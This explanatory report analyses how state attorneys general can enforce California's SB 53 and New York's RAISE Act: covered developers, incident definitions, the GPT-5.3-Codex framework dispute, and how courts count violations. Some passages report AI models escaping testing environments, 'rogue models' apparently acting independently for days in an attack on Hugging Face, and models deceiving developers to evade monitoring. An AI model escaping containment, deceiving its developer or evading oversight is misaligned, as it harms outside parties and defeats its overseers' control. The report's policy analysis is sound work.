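# Attorney-General Enforcement of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

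## What the two laws require and who enforces them

California and New York have each passed a law regulating companies that train the most powerful AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, report on each model they release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state attorney general is the official who can take a large developer to court for breaking these duties.

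An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer. Voters in California and New York elect theirs separately from the governor. The office defends the state in court and sues companies on the public's behalf, for instance over false advertising or misuse of personal data.

A suit under either AI law is a civil case. The attorney general files a complaint and ordinarily has to show that the violation more likely happened than not, whereas a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If the state wins a civil suit, the court orders the company to pay it money, while a criminal case can end in a conviction and sometimes prison. An agency fine is also civil, but the agency itself holds the hearing and orders payment, and a judge sees the matter only if the company challenges the order. California allows only lawsuits, while New York allows both lawsuits and agency fines. In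 the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that contains the final RAISE Act, section 1427 lets the attorney general sue, and section 1428 lets an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) charge an unregistered developer $1,000 a day "after notice and hearing". Court penalties are much larger, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

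### How the laws came about

Both laws follow a stricter California bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints the veto message, in which Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom then commissioned a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, built its principles on "trust but verify". Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations.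 Late amendments narrowed the bill further by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own bill that June, which still prohibited deployment that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on the condition, according to the law firm Davis Polk, that legislators pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law. Hochul signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They replaced the original article with a text that follows SB 53 almost word for word and omits the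 prohibition on unreasonably risky deployment.

### Which companies the laws cover

Both laws use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", meaning single steps of arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 therefore becomes a large one only in 2027.

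The RAISE Act does not cover businesses that only use, host or build applications on another company's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. California's matching definition should give the same result. It is less clear whether the laws cover a company that heavily retrains another firm's open model, because the definition counts the original training run together with later modifications but does not specify who must have done the original run.

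The laws' geographic reach is less settled. The RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. SB 53 has no comparable territorial clause. A&O Shearman reads it as applying to developers that train in California, whereas Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* takes the omission to mean that the law may reach beyond the state. Morrison Foerster's reading fits the text better, because the definitions do not mention where training happens.

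Both laws impose some duties on smaller frontier developers, but their penalty sections cover only large ones. If a startup with a frontier model and $200 million in revenue fails to report an incident, it has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot collect a penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The duties side by side

The table compares the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with New York's amended act. Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency.

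| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a document on ten risk-management topics; review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same, but the document must describe the topics "in detail" |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | Publish before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same |
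| Reports on internal use | Large frontier developers | Send Cal OES a summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Send the DFS office the same summary every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Tell Cal OES within 15 days of discovery | Tell the DFS office within 72 hours |
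| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| No materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers, about catastrophic risk; large ones also about following their framework | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Same |
| Registration | Large frontier developers | None | File a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs |

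Both laws centre on the framework, in which a developer explains, among other things, how it decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer must publish the framework, "implement" it and "comply with" it.

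The two states' framework requirements are nearly identical, though Morrison Foerster describes them as fully so. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general could therefore find it easier than California's to argue that a framework with little detail is inadequate. No court has yet ruled on New York's wording.

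Developers must publish a transparency report with each release. They may include it in the system card, the technical document that AI companies already tend to publish with a new model. The basic report has seven items, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which means an investigator can ask for it.

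Release reports don't cover models that a company is still using only internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the separate internal-use summaries by saying that the most serious risks may appear well before deployment. Companies submit these summaries to the state confidentially, so the public does not see them.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

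Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which both laws define in the same way. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
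- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Harm does not count if it comes from information already public in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a combination of software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage.

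Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers only four kinds of event. The first three are unauthorized access to, alteration of, or theft of a model's weights that results in "death or bodily injury"; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and loss of control over a model "causing death or bodily injury". The fourth, which requires no injury, occurs when a model uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

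These limits exclude many incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If such a break-in hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, it is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. Legislators' late amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain incident categories to events that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. SB 53's whistleblower protections keep a wider definition, which also covers a theft of model weights that damages only property.

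California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support "a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore cannot extend New York's deadline by delaying its formal determination. In both states, developers send the 24-hour notice to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police, and must still file the ordinary report with Cal OES or the DFS office afterwards.

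### Who receives the reports and who sues

Neither state's attorney general is the first to receive developers' reports. California's bill originally sent incident reports to the attorney general, but the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators changed the recipient to the Office of Emergency Services.

Cal OES now runs a confidential online portal where developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where members of the public can also report incidents. It must review developers' incident reports and, from 1 January 2027, produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined figures. It cannot fine anyone or bring a case. It also has little power to make rules, though it may designate federal reporting standards that developers can follow instead of California's. The Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of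 who is covered, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Under SB 53, Cal OES receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries, but the attorney general can sue. The law allows but does not require Cal OES to pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", a phrase broad enough to include the attorney general. That clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, and another limits access to them to staff with a specific need to know. The attorney general does receive reports directly from developers' safety employees, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation.

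New York gives its agency more to do. The DFS office, named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), registers large developers, receives their reports, and publishes a list of those registered. It can write rules to implement the act and may consider adding reporting or publication requirements, so New York's duties could grow without a new statute. It may forward incident reports and internal-use summaries to other agencies, and it "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September. Its registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI unit to enforce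 the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Summaries of the two laws sometimes blur this split. A comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists Cal OES as California's enforcement body, but SB 53's civil penalty is recovered through an action "brought only by the Attorney General".

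### What the laws leave to the developer

SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, and neither does the amended RAISE Act. The legislatures set the deadlines, the list of topics, the basic contents of a transparency report and the rule against false statements. The developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous, which tests to run, what result is bad enough to act on, what to do then, and how far to involve outsiders. A report that truthfully states that no outside evaluator took part satisfies the requirement to disclose outside evaluators' involvement.

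An attorney general can more easily prove that a developer broke a specific promise than a vague one. Suppose one developer's framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and the company then releases a model without the test. The state can show the breach by comparing the promise with what the company did. Suppose a second developer promises only to consider appropriate evaluations, and releases a similar model that is also untested. The danger to the public is the same, but the state has a much weaker case because the company promised less. An attorney general could still argue that such vague language does not describe at all how the company handles the topic, and New York's "in detail" wording would support that argument.

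Supporters regard this freedom as the point of the design. John Bailey, comparing the two laws with a similar one in Illinois in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandated transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case for leaving companies room to experiment. For Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and their disclosures will supply the evidence for later rules. (Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group, is one of the co-authors, so this is partly a defence by a designer.)

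Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues instead that agencies should be able to set standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. The supporters' argument seems stronger against detailed test procedures, which would quickly become outdated, than against a simple requirement to test for a few named dangers before release.

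Newsom has since moved towards the critics' position. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The recommendations that followed on 18 November propose mandatory independent testing and baseline standards set by the state rather than by companies, but they are not yet law. For now, California's attorney general judges whether a developer tested a model properly by the framework that the developer wrote.

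## What counts as a violation

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. New York's penalty clause, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), lists the same four violations in almost the same words.

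To prove any violation, the attorney general has to show that the defendant is a large frontier developer. Revenue is fairly easy to document, but companies often keep training compute secret, so the attorney general may need internal records or an expert's estimate. In New York, the attorney general must also show that the model is connected to the state. A company that has registered there as a large developer will struggle to deny its status or that connection.

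Neither clause makes intent, negligence or injury a condition of liability. Read literally, both make a company liable for an honest mistake that hurt nobody, and the court considers how serious the mistake was when it sets the penalty. Only the ban on false statements has an exception for good faith. The California Legislature instructed courts to construe SB 53 "liberally", which should help the state where the statute is unclear. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The RAISE Act contains neither provision.

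### Missing or inadequate documents

This ground covers frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risks. Because the statutes refer to a "compliant" document, the attorney general can sue over one that exists but omits required content. The state must show that the duty had arisen, the deadline had passed, and the document was missing or incomplete. For published documents, dated copies of the company's website may be enough proof. For the confidential summaries, the attorney general needs files from the company or the agency that receives the summaries.

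Companies are likely to argue that they had no duty to publish a transparency report, which is due only for a new or "substantially modified" model. Each developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a dispute of this kind, drawing on work by the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the older safety evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further evaluations. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher suspects that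 Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The jump in scores is only circumstantial evidence. To prove a violation, an attorney general would need internal records of which model users were getting.

A developer can also answer that it shared the model only for evaluation, which does not count as deployment, or that it lawfully redacted the missing material.

New York's attorney general has somewhat broader grounds for alleging a violation than California's. Besides requiring detail, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a developer depart from quarterly internal-use summaries only on a schedule that the DFS office has accepted, so a company cannot excuse a late summary by citing a schedule it chose alone. The registration statement is arguably a required document too. If so, an unregistered developer risks a lawsuit by the attorney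 general as well as the DFS office's daily fine, which the act describes as "in addition to any other penalty".

### False or misleading statements

To prove a false-statement violation, the attorney general must show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework. Neither act defines "materially". In other fields, courts usually ask whether the matter would have been important to a reasonable person, and they would probably start from that test here. Neither act limits the ban to published documents, so a remark in an interview or a line in a confidential filing could violate it.

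The state would compare the statement with what the company's staff knew at the time, using test results, internal messages, minutes of safety meetings and employees' testimony.

The ban exempts a statement that was both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception to SB 53 in late amendments, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, and New York adopted the same wording. An executive who sincerely calls a model safe without reading the failed tests has acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. An executive who has decent evidence for a claim but privately believes it is false has not acted in good faith. Facts that emerge later should not defeat the exception, though a company that repeats the claim after learning them has a much weaker defence. Neither act specifies who must prove that the exception applies.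 Courts often put that burden on the party relying on an exception, but no court has decided the question for either law.

The exception covers only statements. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework may therefore avoid a penalty for saying it complied but still face one for failing to comply.

### Unreported incidents

To establish a reporting violation, the state must prove that an event met one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident, that it involved the developer's frontier model, and that the developer missed the reporting deadline. Server logs, incident tickets and staff messages would show who knew what and when.

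The two states differ most on when a company is considered to know about an incident. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a company can argue that it had discovered no such incident until its investigators concluded that the event qualified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes staff triaging and investigating an event, then analysing whether the law requires a report. That argument fails in New York if employees already had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

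Companies will also dispute the definition. In the deception category, the state must show that the behaviour arose outside a test designed to provoke it and that it materially increased catastrophic risk, and both sides will probably need expert witnesses. Lawyers could argue over both requirements in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which KQED reported began during OpenAI's test of its models' hacking ability.

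A developer has another defense if the state has approved a federal reporting standard as a substitute and the developer has declared that it will follow that standard. In New York, the developer must still send the DFS office a copy of each federal report. New York's clause also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm. That argument might make a violation less severe, but it does not explain why a company failed to report.

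### Breaking one's own framework

The attorney general has to identify the framework legally in force, a commitment in it, the facts that triggered the commitment, and conduct that fell short of it. The natural place to start is the published framework and the model's system card, followed by internal test results and records of who approved the release.

The company can reply that its framework required less than the state claims, that the event triggering the commitment never occurred, or that it had already changed the framework. The last reply is possible because a developer has 30 days to publish a material modification, and during that time the rules staff follow may differ from those on the website. An attorney general would look for dated proof, such as a board approval, that the change came before the conduct.

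### Duties without a penalty

Both acts penalize only large frontier developers, so smaller ones owe no penalty under either act for breaking their duties. California's legislators seem to have intended this. In SB 53's findings, they wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and added that those companies' models might require further legislation. Both acts leave other laws intact, so an attorney general could still try a general consumer-protection claim against a small developer.

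Large developers must also review their frameworks every year and keep unredacted copies of redacted documents for five years. Neglecting either duty carries no penalty in itself, because it is not a failure to publish, transmit or report anything. But a company that makes the same promise in its framework can be liable for breaking it. OpenAI commits in its framework to an assessment at least once every 12 months, so skipping one would breach the framework.

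### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets danger thresholds and the safeguards each requires. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

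The safeguards at issue protect against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developer or works against the developer's intentions. A table in the framework lists the risks of each capability level in one column and the safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column describes models that could evade OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

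OpenAI reads the phrase in the risk column as a condition on the safeguard. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the results and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

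Critics rejected both the reading and the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove that its model lacked an ability the company had no reliable way to measure, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

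The critics have the better reading of the main table, since any condition on a safeguard should be stated beside it. A second table in the framework is less clear. In its row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a misalignment report if a model reaches High "in any of the Tracked Categories", which include biology as well as cybersecurity. That seems to favour the critics, but the column is headed "Potential response", and the row might apply only to models that have long-range autonomy. Read literally, the row would also have covered the earlier models that OpenAI treated as High in biology.

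If California's attorney general brought the case as a breach of the framework, OpenAI's own system card would supply much of the evidence. In it, the company wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact, so this monitoring would not be adequate for the report justifying its safeguards against internal risks. The card also records that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after "tens of hours of analysis" on difficult hacking tasks. This is relevant to long-range autonomy, but does not show that the model could run an entire attack unaided. The state would still have to prove that OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale", because the disputed safeguard depends on internal use, not the public release.

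The attorney general would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework, but it published that document on 28 May. It could argue that the Preparedness Framework had always been voluntary, but it would then have to identify another document that met its duty to publish a framework from 1 January, or it could be accused of violating that duty instead. In its published replies to the allegation, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not dispute that the document applied.

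A claim that OpenAI made a false statement would be weaker than a claim that it broke the framework. Near the start of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which could mislead a reader who stopped there. But it disclosed its narrower interpretation and the limits of its monitoring later in the same document. That disclosure is evidence of good faith, and the "in conjunction with" wording gives OpenAI some basis for calling its interpretation reasonable. Neither point is a defence to the framework claim.

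No official finding on the allegation is publicly known. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the complaint's caption cited the state's general business and nuisance law, not SB 53.

The argument about autonomy resumed after the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer claim its models lacked autonomy. The attack involved newer models, so it does not prove what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. Other critics argued that the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development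 until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because one test for that level is whether a model can find unknown software flaws "of all severity levels".

### Whether enforcement rewards vague promises

Because a specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one, a company has a reason to promise less. An episode at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows the risk of being specific. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Under SB 53, an attorney general could have compared the two numbers, and xAI would have had to point to that exception in the text of its rule.

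Two leading developers have since separated their legal frameworks from their more detailed voluntary policies. Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. OpenAI announced its own legal framework in May, writing that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI 2026). OpenAI's two documents describe the top level of hacking ability in nearly identical words. The Preparedness Framework pledges to halt development at that level, while the legal framework promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable. The legal framework also omits the misalignment requirement at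 issue in February, so the same conduct would be harder to penalize today.

This suggests, but does not prove, that fear of enforcement caused the change. A company may want one public document that meets several laws, and OpenAI wrote its framework for European rules as well as California's. Competition also weakens promises, independently of the law. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, said its strict commitments had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic dropped its central pledge to pause from the voluntary policy in February 2026, even though it already had a separate document for SB 53. Vague drafting also predates the law. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that even OpenAI's more detailed document commits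 the company to very little.

Defenders of the statutes can answer that a company has to commit to something. Its framework must cover all ten required topics, and SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so a statement of good intentions does not qualify. An attorney general could therefore challenge an empty framework as non-compliant without having to find a broken promise.

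That answer is stronger when a developer says nothing about a topic than when it is vague. An earlier version of SB 53, preserved in CalMatters' bill history, required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators replaced those words with a requirement to describe how a developer "approaches" each topic. A company accused of vagueness in California would cite that change as evidence that the legislature considered requiring detail and decided against it. OpenAI's legal framework would probably survive a vagueness challenge there because it sets out tiers of capability and a general method for choosing safeguards. It is more vulnerable in New York, where the state could argue that referring to "appropriate" mitigations does not describe "in detail" how the company handles a model that reaches a given tier.

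Companies would gain less by promising little if the law gave every developer more specific duties. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to add rules to SB 53 in August 2026. Meanwhile, the ban on false statements gives the attorney general some power over the voluntary policies. It covers any material statement a company makes about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document contains the underlying promise. OpenAI may be free to depart from a pledge that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, but it risks a penalty if it does so and tells the public that it kept the pledge.

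## Penalty caps and how violations are counted

Once an attorney general proves a violation, the court decides how much the developer must pay. The total depends on the number of violations and the penalty for each. Both legislatures capped the penalty per violation, but neither told courts how to count violations.

### The caps

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which contains SB 53's penalty clause, makes a large frontier developer liable for up to $1 million per violation, "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation". New York's RAISE Act caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, also depending on severity. Neither law sets a minimum. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

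Both caps used to be ten times higher. California legislators cut theirs from $10 million shortly before passing the bill, according to the Assembly floor analysis in CalMatters' collection of bill documents. Until the March 2026 amendments, New York's act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster notes.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thought even the lower figure was excessive. In a letter reprinted in the floor analysis, they objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked that companies have at least 60 days to fix a mistake before facing a penalty. Legislators did not put a grace period in the penalty clause. But the trade groups treated the maximum fine as the standard one. Because the amount depends on severity, the fine for a clerical error should be far less than $1 million,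 though no court has yet said how much less.

Severity is also the only factor named in either clause. California's antitrust law has the same $1 million ceiling, but *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* requires courts to weigh a list of circumstances, including the number of violations, how long they lasted and whether they were willful. The equivalent list in California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) includes the defendant's assets and net worth. A court could fairly treat a deliberate violation as more severe than an accidental one, but a company's wealth is harder to treat as part of severity. An attorney general may seek a larger penalty against a very rich developer on the ground that a small one would not deter it, and the developer can answer that a missing report is equally serious whoever failed to file it.

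Under the act as published by the New York State Senate, the DFS office's fine of $1,000 a day applies both when a developer fails to register and when it leaves false information in its disclosure statement uncorrected. If the developer has not paid its share of the office's costs, the office can also levy an amount equal to the debt. A full year without registration would cost $365,000 in daily fines, about a third of what a court could order for a first violation.

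### What could count as one violation

A court could count violations by document, statement, incident, broken commitment, model, day or person misled. The wording of the two acts partly settles the question, because both penalty clauses use the singular in "a compliant document", "a statement" and "an incident". The natural reading is one violation for each deficient document, each false statement and each unreported incident. A transparency report that omits three required items would then be one violation, because the developer owed one document.

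The wording gives no such guide for a breach of the framework. Suppose a developer promises a safeguard against theft of its model weights, then runs two models without it for 90 days. A court could find one violation for the broken promise, two for the two models, or 180 if it counted each model on each day separately. The maximum penalty would be $1 million, $2 million or $180 million under SB 53, and $1 million, $4 million or $538 million in New York.

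Developers have good arguments against counting each day as a separate violation. California legislators have written daily penalties into other laws when they wanted them. The state's AI Transparency Act makes each day "a discrete violation" with a $5,000 penalty (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*). A law on carbon-offset disclosures sets a penalty of up to $2,500 for each day that information is missing from a company's website, capped at $500,000 in total (*Cal. Health & Saf. Code § 44475.3*). SB 53's penalty clause has neither a daily rule nor an overall limit. Counting days would also undo the late amendment that lowered the cap, since a document ten days overdue would again expose its developer to $10 million.

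New York developers can make the same argument using the text of a single act. Section 1428 lets the DFS office impose a fine for "each day" without registration, but the attorney general's penalty clause, one section earlier, omits those words.

An attorney general can reply that a California court has counted violations by the day under laws that do not mention days. That decision is one of three that show how much a judge's choice of unit can change the total penalty.

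### How California courts have chosen

All three cases arose under the state's False Advertising Law, and the two later ones also arose under the UCL. Each law now allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but neither defines a violation. The state can collect penalties under both laws for the same conduct.

The oldest case is the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Superior Court* (1973), usually called *Jayhill* after one of the defendants. The attorney general had sued companies that sold encyclopedias door to door, alleging that their salespeople worked from scripts full of misrepresentations. Jayhill's pitch allegedly contained at least 25. The attorney general wanted to count each misrepresentation as a separate violation, which would have made the company liable for $62,500 per customer approached.

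The justices thought it "unreasonable to assume" that legislators intended a penalty of that size for soliciting one person. They ruled that each person who heard the misrepresentations counted as one violation, so Jayhill would owe at most $2,500 per customer approached, regardless of how many falsehoods the salesperson told or whether the customer bought anything. The court was deciding before trial whether the complaint could go forward, so it ordered no penalty and calculated no total.

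*Jayhill* could help an AI developer whose framework or system card contains several false sentences. The developer would argue that one misleading document is one violation. The state would answer that SB 53 penalizes a developer that "makes a statement", which suggests counting each statement. The state's textual argument is stronger when the sentences concern separate matters, such as biological-weapons tests and theft of model weights. When they repeat one claim in different words, *Jayhill*'s objection to stacking penalties is more persuasive.

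The California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2017) counted violations by the day. Overstock, an online retailer, showed its own price beside a higher comparison price and calculated the customer's saving. Employees sometimes invented the comparison price with a formula, took it from a similar product, or looked for the highest price anyone charged. One customer bought patio sets at $449 each, against a supposed list price of $999, and found a Walmart sticker for $247 on one of the tables. A group of county district attorneys sued.

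The trial judge considered counting one violation for each Californian who had seen the pages, each sale made through them, or each day on which Overstock broke the law. The judge rejected the first two methods partly because either would have produced penalties of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The judge counted days instead, at $3,500 a day until October 2008, made up of $1,000 for each of the three deceptive practices and $500 for the company's lack of controls. After Overstock introduced a team to check prices, the rate fell to $2,000 a day until the trial began in September 2013. The penalties totaled $6,828,000.

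Overstock appealed, arguing among other things that no published case had upheld so large a penalty. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, noting that the judge had ordered no refunds and had taken that into account, and that an appeal court overturns a penalty only for a clear abuse of discretion.

The state can cite *Overstock* as precedent for counting violations by day under a law that doesn't mention days. Its reasoning helps the state less, because the trial judge chose that method because it gave the smallest of the three totals. Under SB 53, whose penalty ceiling is 400 times the UCL's, counting by day would usually give one of the largest totals.

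California generally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the people of the state. The UCL has its own four-year limit, which the California Court of Appeal applied in an unpublished part of its *Overstock* opinion. SB 53's penalty clause has no time limit of its own, so the one-year rule would probably apply. An attorney general who investigates for 18 months before suing could then lose the ability to seek penalties for the earliest violations, unless the company agrees to suspend the time limit, as Overstock did.

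The largest penalty in these cases came from counting each communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California's attorney general proved that the company and its subsidiary Ethicon had hidden the risks of surgical mesh implanted to treat pelvic conditions. Tushnet (2022), in *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal*, reports that the trial court counted 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. At $1,250 each, half the maximum, the penalties came to nearly $344 million.

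The Court of Appeal found one error, according to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*. The trial judge had penalized thousands of conversations without enough evidence of what was said in them, according to the copy of the opinion on file with the U.S. Supreme Court (2022). The appeal judges struck out the penalties for sales visits, company-sponsored meals and health fairs. By the figures the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) quotes from the opinion, those three categories accounted for 33,565 violations and about $42 million in penalties. The remaining penalties, about $302 million, became final when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case in February 2023, according to NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

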